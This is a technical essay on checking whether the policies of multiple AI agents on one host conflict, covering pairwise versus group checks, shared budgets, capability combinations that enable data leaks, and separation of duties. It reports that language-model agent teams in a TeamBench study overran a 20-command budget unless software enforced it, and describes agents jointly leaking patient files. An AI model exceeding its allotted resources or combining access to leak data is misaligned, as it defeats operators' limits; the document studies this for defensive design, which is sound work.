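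Some kinds of rule are quick to check no matter how densely they overlap. Suppose each of fifty agents keeps a backup in one of two buildings, and each pair of agents has one rule, which either requires their backups to be in the same building or requires them to be in different buildings. The checker can pick a building for one agent, use 49 of the rules to place the others, and test each of the remaining 1,176 rules once. Heng shows that this always finds a contradiction if there is one. Finding the smallest set of rules to change to remove the contradiction is much harder, and no known method does it quickly in every case.

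### Testing agents together with covering arrays

Some conflicts appear only when the agents run, so the operator has to test the agents together. If each of ten agents can be on or off, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to test. These are the 1,013 groups in the table, the ten cases in which one agent runs alone, and the case in which none runs.

A covering array is a set of tests chosen so that every pair, or every triple, appears in all its possible settings. For the clinic's three agents, four tests are enough to cover every pair:

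| Test | Booking | Billing | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | On | On |
| 2 | On | Off | Off |
| 3 | Off | On | Off |
| 4 | Off | Off | On |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of on and off. Testing every combination of three agents would take eight runs. The savings increase with more agents, because each run tests many pairs or triples at once. Ten agents form 120 triples, according to training slides from NIST (2019), the US standards institute. Each triple has eight on/off settings, so there are 960 settings to cover. LogiGear Magazine prints an array that covers all 960 in 13 tests.

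*Partial Covering Arrays* (Sarkar, Colbourn and colleagues, 2016) gives a general bound: the number of tests needed to cover every group of t factors out of k, with v values each, grows no faster than (t − 1) · vᵗ · log k. Going from 10 agents to 100 doubles log k, while the number of triples rises from 120 to 161,700. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) explain the method in a NIST guide and point to free software that generates the arrays.

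An array that covers every pair may still miss a conflict that needs three agents. The four tests above include a run with all three on, so they would expose the clinic's conflict over the summary. Swapping every "on" with "off" gives another array that covers every pair but never runs all three agents together, so it would miss that conflict. Because language-model agents vary from run to run, an operator would also have to repeat each test several times. With ten repeats each, 13 tests could become 130 runs.

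### What the checks have cost in practice

Felty and Namjoshi checked every pair of ten telephone features for conflicts. On average, a pair required 18 comparisons of individual properties and took 20 minutes on a large computer of the time. At that rate, all 45 pairs would take about 15 hours. They found at least one conflict in 27 of the pairs.

Adding a feature creates more pairs to check but doesn't make any one pair harder to check. At 20 minutes a pair, fifty features would take 17 days and a hundred would take 69. Computers are far faster now, but a hundred features would still take 110 times as long as ten. A single pair can also take a long time when the checker has to explore many possible states of the telephone system. *Feature interaction detection by pairwise analysis of LTL properties*, a case study of a basic call service, reports that the number of states and the number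 of properties to check both grew rapidly. To manage this growth, the study treated symmetrical cases as one and automated the runs.

Gorse and colleagues reduced the work by first filtering the features with simple logical rules, then running detailed tests only on suspicious pairs. On nine features from the telephone company Mitel, the filter flagged 43 possible clashes. They had a detailed model of six of the nine features, and tests on it found no actual conflicts because Mitel's designers had already resolved them. Filtering saves time on the harmless pairs but leaves false alarms for someone to investigate. Gorse and colleagues checked only pairs for efficiency, and they say their tool cannot analyze features such as three-way calling for clashes among more than two features.

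Most of the work of checking for conflicts in O-RAN is running the apps. PACIFISTA runs each app by itself in a test network and collects thousands of samples of its behavior, repeating this for each set of network conditions. It then compares the resulting profiles in pairs, which took about twenty seconds in the prototype. When an operator wants to add an app, the tool compares the new app's profile with those of the apps already running, which don't need to be tested again.

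The follow-up paper *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2026) explains that running apps together under different timings does not scale because the work grows combinatorially. Each test batch in the paper lasted at least ten minutes. With one ten-minute batch per test, ten apps would take 100 minutes to test individually, seven and a half hours in pairs, and about a week in every possible group.

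They avoid most of this by calculating the joint behavior from the individual profiles. They weight each app's profile by how often the app acts, so an app that acts every 0.1 seconds counts fifty times as much as one that acts every 5 seconds. The formula works for any number of apps, but they tested it with only two. They also assume that an app behaves much the same when other apps are present. This may be reasonable for a simple controller but is doubtful for language-model agents, which adjust their plans to what they find.

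Another approach is to look for a conflict only after performance drops. The detector in *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case* (2024) starts with a performance measure that has dropped and looks up which app changed a related setting. This takes about half a millisecond on average because the detector doesn't search through pairs, but it can't prevent the initial drop.

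Few of these measurements go beyond pairs. *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (2026) compares earlier studies, and those it lists that used real radio equipment ran two apps. A simulation in the same list ran between 5 and 50 synthetic apps. The growth formulas are exact, but there is little direct evidence of how much work it takes to check ten or fifty real agents on one host.

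## When checking every pair is enough

The policies of any two of the clinic's agents have exactly one permitted place in common for storing the patient summary, but no place is permitted by all three. A host that checked only pairs would find no conflict and would then have nowhere to put the summary.

These three policies form a minimal conflict, which means the agents cannot satisfy all three but could satisfy any two. Every set of conflicting policies contains a minimal conflict, which can be found by removing policies one at a time as long as the rest still conflict. A pair check will find a minimal conflict of two policies but miss one of three, because every pair among the three passes. Checking every pair is therefore enough exactly when no minimal conflict has more than two policies, and checking every group of k is enough exactly when none has more than k.

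The clinic's conflict concerns one decision. Heng gives an example with three decisions, A, B and C, each with two possible values. Its three rules are A = B, B = C and A ≠ C. In the clinic, each agent might keep a backup in one of two buildings. The owners of Booking and Billing have agreed to use the same building, as have the owners of Billing and Records, but the owners of Booking and Records have agreed to use different buildings. The agents can keep any two of these agreements but not all three.

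Heng points out that pair checks miss this conflict only if the agents compare what each considers possible. Once each agent has picked a building, at least one of the three agreements is broken, and the check on that pair fails.

### Fixed actions and rules about two agents

Checking every pair is enough if every agent has committed to a specific action and every rule concerns at most two agents. An example of such a rule is that Billing must not export invoices while Records is restoring files. A combined plan is unacceptable only if it breaks a rule, and a check on the agents that rule concerns will find the violation.

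Checking every pair is no longer guaranteed to be enough while the agents still have choices to make. Suppose the server has two nightly maintenance slots, each agent needs one, and no two agents may use the same one. Any two agents can comply, but all three can't. If all three pick slots anyway, a pair check will reject the result, but the operator couldn't have learned from pair checks in advance that every result would fail.

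Fantechi, Gnesi and Semini, in *Optimizing Feature Interaction Detection*, prove a related result for software features, that whenever three features conflict, two of them already conflict with each other. They treat each feature as a condition and a fixed list of actions, such as "if the sensors detect smoke, raise the alarm". Two features conflict if, in some state that triggers both, running one prevents the other from running, or if running them in different orders leads to contradictory states.

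The main step of the proof compares the results of running three features in two different orders. If the results contradict each other, some fact is true after one order and false after the other. One feature must have made it true and another made it false, and those two conflict even without the third. If a feature instead fails to run because an earlier one removed a condition it needs, those two features also conflict.

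In their metro train example, one feature raises an alarm when it detects smoke, a second applies the emergency brake when the alarm sounds, and a third disables that brake in tunnels. The second and third features conflict whenever the alarm sounds in a tunnel, whatever set it off, although smoke in a tunnel can make this look like a conflict among all three. The pair check finds the conflict only if it considers every state that could trigger both features, including states caused by other features.

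The result applies to AI agents only to the extent that fixed rules describe their behavior. It may suit the automatic rules that a host runs around its agents better than the agents themselves, which can respond to the same state in different ways. Fantechi and colleagues also exclude two cases. In the first, three features together exhaust the memory when no two of them would, and the same problem arises with a shared budget. In the second, a program includes some code only when the developer selects three particular features, so an error in that code can appear only with all three.

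### Ranges and boxes

When the agents still have to choose, pair checks are enough if each policy permits an unbroken range of numbers. Suppose the clinic's agents must agree on how long to keep the summary:

| Agent | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Booking | 30 days | 90 days |
| Billing | 60 days | 365 days |
| Records | 45 days | 120 days |

The largest minimum is Billing's 60 days and the smallest maximum is Booking's 90, so any value from 60 to 90 days lies in all three ranges. Any number of agents' ranges share at least one value when every pair overlaps. If the largest minimum exceeded the smallest maximum, the ranges of the two agents that set those limits would not overlap.

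*Voting in Agreeable Societies* (Berg, Norine and colleagues, 2008) proves this for voters who each approve a range of positions on a political spectrum. The proof also covers cases where only certain values are available, such as whole months, as long as every pair of agents shares an available value.

The theorem is useful when an operator has only the results of pair checks, perhaps because the owners negotiated two at a time. An operator with access to all the policies has no reason to use it, because comparing the largest minimum with the smallest maximum is quicker than checking pairs.

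The options must also have an order in which each agent permits an unbroken range. The clinic's three storage places have no such order. If the order is EU cloud, US cloud, on site, then Records permits both ends but not the middle. Putting a different place in the middle moves the gap to another agent's policy, because each pair of places is exactly what one agent permits.

Times of day are a less obvious exception, because the clock is a circle. Suppose three agents need a time for a daily joint job. Booking permits 20:00 to 06:00, Billing permits 04:00 to 14:00, and Records permits 12:00 to 22:00. Every pair shares a two-hour window, but no time suits all three. Berg and colleagues cite a proof that, on a circle, when every pair of participants shares an acceptable option, the only guarantee is that more than half of all participants share one.

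Pair checks also work when each policy sets a separate range for each of several quantities. The permission set is a rectangle for two quantities and a box for more. If every two boxes overlap, then every two ranges for the same quantity also overlap. By the argument about minimums and maximums, each quantity has a value that all the agents accept, and these values together give a point that lies in every box.

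This requires the agents to be free to combine the values. Suppose a cloud service sells only three plans:

| Plan | Storage period | Maximum readers | Which agents permit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 year | 20 | Booking, Records |
| Standard | 2 years | 30 | Booking, Billing |
| Archive | 3 years | 10 | Billing, Records |

Booking permits 1 to 2 years and 20 to 30 readers, Billing permits 2 to 3 years and 10 to 30 readers, and Records permits 1 to 3 years and 10 to 20 readers. Only two years with 20 readers would suit all three agents, and no plan offers that combination, although each pair can agree on a plan. Berg and colleagues warn that results about several dimensions may not hold when the candidates are restricted to a finite list.

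### Overlaps that form a tree

Some rules link decisions, so separate ranges can't express them. In the earlier example, Booking's rule links the place to the storage period, and Billing's links the period to who may read the summary. Each rule amounts to a list of permitted combinations. The two lists agree on their overlap if exactly the same storage periods appear in both. If Booking's list includes a one-year period and Billing's doesn't, the lists disagree, even if both include a two-year period.

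Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis proved in 1983 that pairwise agreement under this stricter check guarantees overall agreement, whatever the lists contain, exactly when the pattern of overlaps is acyclic. *Structure and Complexity of Bag Consistency* (2020) restates their theorem. A pattern is acyclic if it has a join tree, which connects the rules so that, for each decision, all the rules that cover it form one connected part of the tree.

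Overall agreement means that a single list of complete plans could have produced every rule's list. Every combination that any rule permits is then part of at least one complete plan. To see why a join tree guarantees this:

1. Start with any rule and pick any combination it permits, such as the EU cloud for one year.
2. Move to a neighboring rule in the tree. Its list agrees on the overlap, so it contains a combination with the same period. Adopt that combination, which also settles who may read the summary.
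3. Continue outward until every rule has been visited.

No later step can contradict an earlier choice. The rules that cover any one decision form a connected part of the tree, so if a new rule shares a decision with a rule already visited, the neighbor just before it in the tree also covers that decision. The new rule's combination matches that neighbor's, so it matches all the earlier choices.

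The clinic's storage conflict is consistent with the theorem. All three policies cover the same single decision, so their overlaps have a join tree. But the theorem's pair check requires matching lists, and it fails here because Booking permits the EU cloud and Billing does not. Checking only that each pair of agents shares a permitted place does not guarantee that all three share one.

Lists that disagree may still be compatible. To make them agree, the host can delete from each list any combination that has no match in a neighboring list. On a join tree, two sweeps are enough, one from the outermost rules to the center and one back out. If any combinations remain, a complete plan exists. In the clinic's storage conflict, none remain, so there is no complete plan.

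Deleting does not help with the backup agreements, because both buildings appear in every list and there is nothing to delete. *Consistency of Relations over Monoids* (2023) shows that pair checks are enough for a chain of overlapping rules, but not for a ring of three or more. Attaching counts or weights to the permitted combinations does not make pair checks enough for a ring. Some lists arranged in a ring pass every pair check and still conflict as a group, but many others are compatible, so a ring alone is not evidence of a conflict.

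In Heng's examples, a planner, a coder and a tester that pass work down a line have tree-shaped overlaps, while three teams that each share an interface with the other two form a ring. An operator can turn the ring into a star by adding a hub that holds all the shared fields and having each team reconcile only with the hub.

The hub does not remove the conflict, but it lets pair checks detect a conflict they would otherwise miss. In the backup example, the hub's pair checks could all pass only if some list of building choices for all three agents satisfied every agreement. No such list exists, so at least one check must fail. This requires the hub to hold the shared fields themselves, because an orchestrator that receives only summaries has a partial view, as the other agents do.

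Biesel, McSwiggen and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Obstructions to Shared Priors*, find a similar boundary for agents that compare probabilities. In their example, three agents try to identify a metal. The first thinks iron is more likely than platinum, the second thinks bismuth is more likely than iron, and the third thinks platinum is more likely than bismuth. Any two agents have only one metal in common, so no two of them can disagree, but no single set of starting probabilities fits all three.

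They prove that pair checks always suffice for a pattern of overlaps exactly when the pattern has no hole of this kind (technically, when its first cohomology is zero). A fourth agent that considers iron, platinum and bismuth would fill the hole, but it would have to disagree with at least one of the original three. Like the hub, it would turn a hidden group disagreement into one between two agents.

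### When checking groups of a fixed size is enough

If the agents choose among m options, the host never has to check groups of more than m agents. If no option suits everyone, then every option has at least one agent that forbids it. Choosing one such agent for each option gives a group of at most m agents with no option in common. In the clinic, a different agent forbids each place, so the conflict arises only among all three agents together.

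Pair checks are therefore enough when there are only two options. If fifty agents must choose between cloud and on-site storage, and every pair shares an allowed option, then all fifty share one. With m options, checking groups of up to m agents is enough, but a smaller limit can miss conflicts. If m agents each forbid a different option, the whole group has no option left, though any m − 1 of them still do.

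The limit helps little when the agents face many linked decisions. Ten yes-or-no decisions give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible plans, so a conflict could in principle involve 1,024 agents.

Helly's theorem (1913) covers numeric limits that link several quantities. It requires each agent's permission set to be convex, meaning that if the agent permits two settings, it also permits every setting on the straight line between them. With d quantities, if every group of d + 1 agents has a setting they all permit, then there is a setting that all the agents permit. For one quantity, this is the result about ranges, where checking pairs is enough. For two, the host may have to check triples.

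Suppose the clinic divides an archive between the cloud and its own premises. Booking permits at most 10 gigabytes in the cloud, Billing permits at most 10 on site, and Records requires at least 30 in total. Each pair of rules can be satisfied. Storing 10 gigabytes in the cloud and 20 on site satisfies Booking and Records, 20 in the cloud and 10 on site satisfies Billing and Records, and 10 in each place satisfies Booking and Billing. But all three rules can't be satisfied at once, because Booking's and Billing's limits allow at most 20 gigabytes in total. Records' rule sets a minimum for the sum of the two amounts, so its permission set isn't a box.

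The proof for two quantities needs only a drawing. Take four agents, and suppose every three of them share a setting. Let P₁ be a setting that everyone except perhaps agent 1 permits, P₂ one that everyone except perhaps agent 2 permits, and likewise for P₃ and P₄. There are two cases:

- One point lies in the triangle formed by the others. Say it is P₄. Agent 4 permits all three corners, so by convexity it permits P₄ too. The other agents already permit it.
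- The points form a four-sided figure whose diagonals cross. Say one diagonal joins P₁ and P₃. Agents 2 and 4 permit both of its ends, so they permit the crossing point. Agents 1 and 3 permit both ends of the other diagonal, so they permit the crossing point as well.

Either way, all four agents share a setting. For a fifth agent, we can replace two of the policies with their intersection, which is also convex, and repeat the argument.

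Helly's theorem does not hold if the agents can use only certain settings. Suppose the clinic must decide whether to keep a cloud copy and whether to keep an on-site copy, and four agents each forbid a different one of the four combinations. Any three agents still have one permitted combination in common, but all four have none. If the combinations are the corners of a square, each agent's permitted corners form a triangle, and all four triangles contain the center. The theorem applies to these triangles, but their common point is not a setting the clinic can use, because it must either keep each copy or not.

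The number of groups also grows quickly. With five linked quantities, the theorem requires checking every group of six agents, and fifty agents form nearly 16 million such groups. If the limits are linear, as in the archive example, ordinary linear-programming software can test all fifty policies at once. The theorem is more useful for determining how many agents a conflict can involve than for finding one.

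### A conflict that only the whole ring reveals

For rules in general, no fixed group size is enough. Heng proves this with a puzzle about odd and even numbers, which is easiest to see on a ring of ten agents. Each pair of neighbors shares one on/off setting, and each agent's policy concerns only the two settings it shares. Nine agents require their two settings to match, and the tenth requires its two to differ.

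If any one agent leaves, the rest can comply. With the setting on one side of the gap switched on, each later setting around the circle can be chosen to satisfy the next agent. The last setting is on the other side of the gap, and no remaining agent links it to the first. With all ten agents, nine require neighboring settings to match and one requires them to differ, so going all the way around the circle would require the first setting to be both on and off.

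Ten agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more, and only the group of all ten conflicts. Checks limited to any fixed group size will miss a conflict in a larger ring.

A conflict that involves every agent can still be easy to find. In this ring, the host only needs to count the agents that require a difference, because the policies conflict exactly when that number is odd. The host can also combine neighboring rules. For example, two "match" rules in a row imply that the settings at their outer ends match, so one rule can replace both. Repeating this around the ring reveals the contradiction, even though no small group of the original rules contains it.

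Format conversions can fail in the same way. In one of Heng's examples, a design agent converts a beam's length from meters to millimeters, a fabrication agent converts it to inches but divides by 25 instead of 25.4, and a cost agent converts it back to meters. Each conversion looks plausible, but the final length for a one-meter beam is 1.016 meters.

To test how much of a network a checker has to examine, Heng also planted 600 errors in networks of various shapes. Each error passed every check of a single agent or link. Checking loops of up to three links caught 18.3% of the errors, loops of up to four caught 43.8%, and loops of up to six caught 66.2%. The method described earlier for fifty agents and two buildings caught all 600. These results confirm the mathematics, but because the errors were planted, they don't show how often such conflicts arise in practice.

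### How often pair checks miss a conflict

Nobody appears to have measured this for the policies of agents with different owners. The closest evidence comes from ontologies, formal vocabularies that define the kinds of things in a subject and how they relate. Every year, researchers test programs that match terms across seven ontologies about academic conferences. Each program compares the ontologies two at a time and produces links that mark two terms as having the same meaning.

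Heng looked for chains of these links that start at one term and end at a different term in the same ontology. Such a chain implies that two distinct terms mean the same thing, even though each pair of ontologies looks fine. Of 45 networks from 2018 to 2024, 23 had at least one collision that no pair check could detect. In 2025 the same was true of five of seven programs. One typical chain made "Author" equivalent to "Author of paper" in an ontology that lists them as separate terms, one a subtype of the other.

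These collisions are warnings rather than proven errors, because they rest on Heng's assumption that different terms in one ontology should stay distinct. Some evidence suggests that the warnings point to real mistakes. In 2025, 41.7% of links on the suspect chains were missing from the researchers' reference answers, compared with 27.0% of other links, though the reference answers are incomplete.

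In a second study, which used language-model agents, Heng built 40 matching tasks, each containing a conflict that no pair check could detect. When one agent was given all the proposed links, it left no conflicts. When a separate agent handled each pair of ontologies and the results were merged, conflicts remained in 9 of the 40 merges. Pair checks flagged nothing, while a check on the whole network found and removed the conflicts in all nine merges. It also raised no alarms on 20 tasks without conflicts.

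The system told every agent on a faulty chain about the problem, and each dropped its own link, so the agents dropped 47 links to resolve nine conflicts when dropping nine would have been enough. The average score for matching quality fell slightly, from 0.796 to 0.774. Heng chose tasks that contained a conflict to begin with, so 9 in 40 is not the natural rate of such conflicts. The result does show that capable agents can create them when each sees only part of the problem.

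Older evidence from software testing is more favorable to pair checks. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions had to coincide to trigger a failure in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*. Using 109 medical device recalls, they found that testing every pair of settings would have revealed 97% of the flaws. Only three flaws needed more than two conditions, and the most complex needed four. In an early web browser and web server, one or two conditions caused more than 70% of the failures, and no failure needed more than six.

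Testing pairs worked less well in some systems. In the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, it detected over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of the bugs in the software's engine and interfaces. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* concludes that testing pairs is not enough and recommends covering combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance.

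Later studies of configurable software broadly agree. *T-Wise Presence Condition Coverage and Sampling for Configurable Systems* (2022) uses a collection of known faults that includes interactions among two, three, four and five features. *On the Relation of External and Internal Feature Interactions* (2017) finds that most interactions in an encryption library involve two or three features. In the database SQLite, most control-flow interactions involve four features, but only because the same two features take part in every one. A host-wide logging or security agent could similarly become part of conflicts that would otherwise involve only two or three agents.

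The software figures are weaker evidence about policies than they seem. They count input values and settings, not agents, and one agent can contribute several. They also cover only failures that someone noticed and described in enough detail to analyze, and only 109 of the 342 medical-device recalls had that detail. Kuhn and colleagues add that the approach may work less well for software whose behavior depends on sequences of events, and that description fits most AI agents.

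Even so, the two bodies of evidence disagree less than they seem to. In the 2025 ontology networks, checking triangles would have caught 78% of the collisions that pair checks missed. Small groups seem to account for most hidden conflicts, but an operator who stops at pairs or triples will probably miss some.

Telephone engineers have argued over the same question for more than twenty years. In a contest at a feature-interaction workshop in 2000, a three-way interaction counted as "true" only if it needed all three features and could not be reduced to a conflict between two. According to Fantechi and colleagues, the contest produced no true example, and its organizers denied that any existed but gave no proof. But *An Algorithm for Detecting 3-Way Feature Interactions* (Kawauchi and Ohta, 2004) reports 82 three-way interactions among 12 telephone services.

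Much of the disagreement may be about definitions. Fantechi and colleagues prove that true three-way interactions cannot occur under their definition, but acknowledge that they can under others. The claim that such interactions are rare is therefore a good reason to skip a group check only if the agents' policies fit the definition that claim relies on.

### Choosing a check

For a given joint action, an operator can work through these steps and stop at the first that applies:

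1. If the host can read every participant's policy as a list of options or a set of ranges, intersect all of them. The clinic can stop here, and pair checks would add nothing.
2. If every agent has already fixed its action, test each rule on the agents it concerns. Pair checks are enough if no rule concerns more than two.
3. If the agents still have to make one choice, count the options. With two options, check pairs. With a small number m, check groups of m, or the whole group if it has fewer members.
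4. If they have to settle freely adjustable quantities, check pairs when each policy gives every quantity its own unbroken range. When convex limits link d quantities, check groups of d + 1 or use a solver on all the policies at once.
5. If the rules link several decisions, map which rules cover which decisions. When the map has a join tree, delete the combinations that neighboring rules can't match and see whether any remain.
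6. Otherwise, test all the participants' rules together, or give a hub every shared field and have each agent reconcile with it.

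## Rules that only the whole group can break

The clinic's server can handle 100 database calls a minute, and each of its three agents may make 40. The host could run every check described so far on the agents' policies, including a check on all three together, and find nothing wrong. None of the policies contains the limit of 100, so comparing them cannot show that the three agents together could exceed it.

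The limit is a group constraint, a rule about the agents' combined conduct. Someone has to write it down before the host can check it. A check for policy conflicts looks for at least one option that satisfies every policy. The clinic's agents pass that check even with the limit included, because they could make 30 calls each. But they could also make 120 without any of them breaking its own owner's rules. For a group constraint, the host therefore has to determine whether the policies allow any combination of actions that breaks it.

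If they do, the host has to track something outside the individual policies. This may be a running total, the agents' combined abilities, the number of parties in a task, or the origin of a piece of information.

### Shared limits

Each of the clinic's three agents can make up to 40 calls a minute, and the server can handle 100. Any two agents can make at most 80, but all three can make 120. In general, if each agent may use up to L units of a resource and the cap is C, any group of up to C/L agents stays within the cap. Here C/L is 2.5, so the largest safe group is a pair. If each agent could make only 10 calls a minute, it would take eleven agents to exceed the cap. An operator who knows the cap can compare it with the sum of all the agents' limits instead of checking each group.

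The sum shows that the agents could exceed the cap, but it doesn't stop them. Heng proves that agents cannot protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending. Suppose two agents share a budget of 10. Each sees that nothing has been spent and spends 6. Each purchase is valid when checked, but together they cost 12.

An obvious remedy is to show every agent the running total. Heng tested this with *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that divides each task among three agents. They run in separate containers, each with only the files and tools it needs. The Planner reads the full requirements but cannot edit files or run code. The Executor edits files and runs commands but sees only a short brief. The Verifier reads the requirements and the Executor's evidence, then passes or fails the work.

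Heng chose a task that allows the whole team 20 command runs and used the same language model throughout, with five runs of each setup:

| Setup | Runs over the limit | Commands per run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 |
| Team that can see the live count | 4 of 5 | Median of 29 |
| Software refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 | Exactly 20 |
| Fixed quotas: 14 for the Executor, 6 for the Verifier | 0 of 5 | At most 20 |

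Showing the agents the count reduced the median from 70 commands to 29, but most teams still exceeded the limit. When the software enforced the limit, it rejected between 1 and 32 further attempts in each run. Enforcement did not noticeably harm the work, as the average task score was 0.874 with it and 0.860 without it.

In an earlier round of the study, the software was meant to keep teams within a budget of 20 shell commands, but it counted entries in an internal ledger instead. Teams issued between 22 and 67 commands, and the guard made no difference. The clinic could make the same mistake by counting database calls when a few very large queries are slowing the server.

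The study is small, with one model and one budgeted task, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between showing the limit and enforcing it (p = 0.024). The TeamBench agents also shared a goal. Agents with different owners have less reason to leave calls for one another, so a visible count may work even less well on a host like the clinic's, though Heng did not test this.

### A central ledger or fixed quotas

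The two setups that worked are examples of two general methods, a central ledger and fixed quotas. With a central ledger, the host counts all the agents' requests together and refuses any that would exceed the cap. With fixed quotas, the operator divides the cap among the agents in advance. The clinic could give each agent 33 calls a minute, for a total of 99. If each agent keeps to its quota, the group cannot exceed the cap, and nobody has to track the total.

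Quotas waste whatever an agent doesn't use. Booking's owner allows it 40 calls, but it would have to stop at 33 even when Billing and Records were idle and the server could handle all 40. The waste grows with the number of agents. Fifty agents would get two calls each, which might be too few for any of them to do its job.

A ledger lets busy agents use the calls that idle agents leave, but every call has to go through it. It must check and update the count in a single step, or simultaneous requests could together exceed the cap. It must also record how many calls are left, because knowing only that some are left is not enough to decide whether to allow a request for five.

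A ledger doesn't ensure fairness either. Booking and Billing could take 40 calls each at the start of a minute and leave 20 for Records. The clinic could combine the methods by reserving 20 calls for each agent and letting all three draw on the remaining 40 through a ledger.

In Heng's runs, teams with quotas scored higher on average (0.960) than teams with a ledger (0.874). This is weak evidence for quotas, because the ledger teams had to meet an extra sign-off requirement. Heng also tried refusing commands once fewer than five would remain. This kept the teams within budget but left part of it unused.

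Quotas work for amounts that add up, such as calls, money or storage. An operator cannot divide a rule against leaking patient files into quotas.

### Combined abilities

Suppose the clinic does not allow readable patient files to leave its premises. Records can place only an encrypted backup of the files in the shared folder. Billing has the key that decrypts backups, and Booking can email attachments to outside addresses. No agent can leak a readable file alone, but the three can do it together.

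Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, offers a way to find such combinations. The model is a directed hypergraph, which consists of abilities and rules about what they lead to. In an ordinary graph, each link goes from one item to one other. In a hypergraph, a link can start from several items and takes effect only when all of them are present. The clinic needs two such rules:

- An encrypted backup and the key give a readable file.
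- A readable file and outside email give a leak.

The central operation in the model is the closure, which finds everything that a set of abilities can lead to:

1. List the abilities that the agents have.
2. Find every rule whose requirements are all on the list, and add its results.
3. Repeat until a pass adds nothing new.

With all three agents, the first pass adds the readable file and the second adds the leak. For n abilities and m rules that each require at most k abilities, computing the closure takes roughly n + m·k steps, so it is quick even on a large host.

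Spera calls a set of abilities safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden, and proves with one example that two safe sets can become unsafe when combined. One agent has ability u₁, another has u₂, and a rule makes the forbidden outcome f follow from having both, so the agents can reach f together but not alone. Approving each agent separately therefore doesn't guarantee that they are safe on the same host.

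According to the paper, this cannot happen in a "pairwise" graph, where every rule lets one ability unlock another on its own. The term has nothing to do with checking pairs of agents. In such a graph, anything a group can reach is also within reach of one of its members, so checking the agents individually is enough.

Checking pairs of agents would catch Spera's example, as long as the check computes the closure of the two agents' combined abilities. It would miss the leak at the clinic:

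| Agents | What the closure adds | Leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Records and Billing | Readable file | No |
| Records and Booking | Nothing | No |
| Billing and Booking | Nothing | No |
| All three | Readable file, then leak | Yes |

Records and Booking can send out only the encrypted backup, and Billing and Booking have no file to send. Each rule requires only two abilities, but the leak requires all three agents because one rule produces an ability that the next rule needs. A longer chain of such rules could require all fifty agents on a host, so checking pairs can miss a leak even when every rule requires only two abilities.

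Checking the whole group is simpler because removing abilities from a safe set never makes it unsafe. If the closure of all fifty agents' abilities contains nothing forbidden, every smaller group is safe too.

If the closure contains something forbidden, the operator has to find out which abilities are responsible. A minimal unsafe set is a set of abilities that leads to a forbidden outcome, but doesn't if any one of them is removed. According to Spera's coalition criterion, a group of agents is unsafe exactly when their combined abilities include at least one such set. In the clinic, the set is the encrypted backup, the key and outside email. Taking any one of these away from every agent that has it prevents the leak.

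The number of agents needed to cause the leak depends on how the abilities are distributed among them. If Billing's owner also let it send outside email, Records and Billing could cause the leak by themselves, and a pair check would find it.

The host can find one minimal unsafe set the same way it finds a minimal conflict, by removing abilities one at a time. Finding all of them may be impractical because there can be so many. Suppose a leak takes 20 steps, and either of two abilities is enough for each step. Each choice of one ability per step is a minimal unsafe set, so there are 2²⁰ of them, or about a million. No known method finds the smallest set quickly in every case.

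Spera claims that even testing whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is hard (coNP-complete). This appears to be a mistake, because the closure procedure can do the test quickly. It takes one run on the whole set, plus one run for each ability with that ability left out.

A complete list of minimal unsafe sets is useful mainly when many different groups form at short notice, because the host can compare each new group with the list. Otherwise the host can recompute the closure. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) rewrites the model as if-then rules in Datalog, a database language, so existing database methods can update the results after a change instead of starting over.

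The closure can make an unsafe group look safe if a rule is missing. It can also flag a safe group, because the model assumes that agents keep every ability they gain and share everything with one another. On a host with fifty agents, some agent can probably read private files and another can probably send email, so the closure may flag a leak even if those two agents never exchange anything. The operator then has to remove abilities that the agents need, or control what they pass to one another.

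Spera examined 900 records of tool-use tasks from two public benchmarks to find out how common joint requirements are. In 42.6% of the records (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench), at least one step needed several abilities at once. Most such steps are presumably harmless. In a trip-booking example, the software can look for the best price only after it has the traveler's profile and the available flights and hotels.

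The figure suggests that a model with only one-to-one rules would describe much ordinary tool use incorrectly. It doesn't measure how often combined abilities are dangerous, or how often they belong to agents with different owners. An automatic rule identified the joint requirements, and people labeled only a tenth of the records by hand. Spera had not yet completed a planned repeat on two other benchmarks.

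### Separation of duties

Some rules set a minimum number of participants so that one dishonest or mistaken person cannot complete a sensitive task alone. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (Li, Tripunitara and Bizri) gives the example of a company that buys goods. The task requires four permissions: to place the order, record the invoice, confirm that the goods arrived, and authorize payment. The company wants the whole task to require at least three people, and it doesn't want anyone to be able to both place the order and authorize payment.

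A task needs at least k people if no k − 1 people hold all the required permissions between them. The company therefore checks each person for a minimum of two, every pair for a minimum of three, and every triple for a minimum of four. Suppose Alice can confirm deliveries and authorize payments, while Bob can place orders and record invoices. Neither can complete the task alone, but together they can, so the company fails its minimum of three.

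Pair checks are therefore enough for a minimum of three people, but not for four. With fifty people, a minimum of four requires checking 19,600 triples, which is easy for a computer. The work grows exponentially with k, and no known method avoids this in every case.

Most systems enforce these minimums indirectly. They give permissions to roles, such as "finance" or "warehouse", and make certain pairs of roles mutually exclusive, so that nobody can hold both. Checking for violations is quick because each exclusion concerns one person at a time, but this check doesn't show whether the exclusions guarantee the minimum.

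Suppose the company makes every pair of roles exclusive, and no role inherits permissions from another. Each person then has at most one role, so k − 1 people have at most k − 1 roles. Holding all the permissions therefore takes at least k people, unless some k − 1 roles already contain them all. In that case, no set of exclusions can enforce that minimum, because k − 1 people could each take one of those roles without breaking any exclusion.

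The clinic might want three agents to take part in every refund, one to request it, one to approve it and one to pay it. If each permission belongs to its own role, the clinic can enforce this by barring any agent from holding two of the roles. But if the clinic creates a "front desk" role that can both request and approve refunds, an agent with that role needs only one other agent to complete a refund. The clinic would have to split the role to enforce the rule this way.

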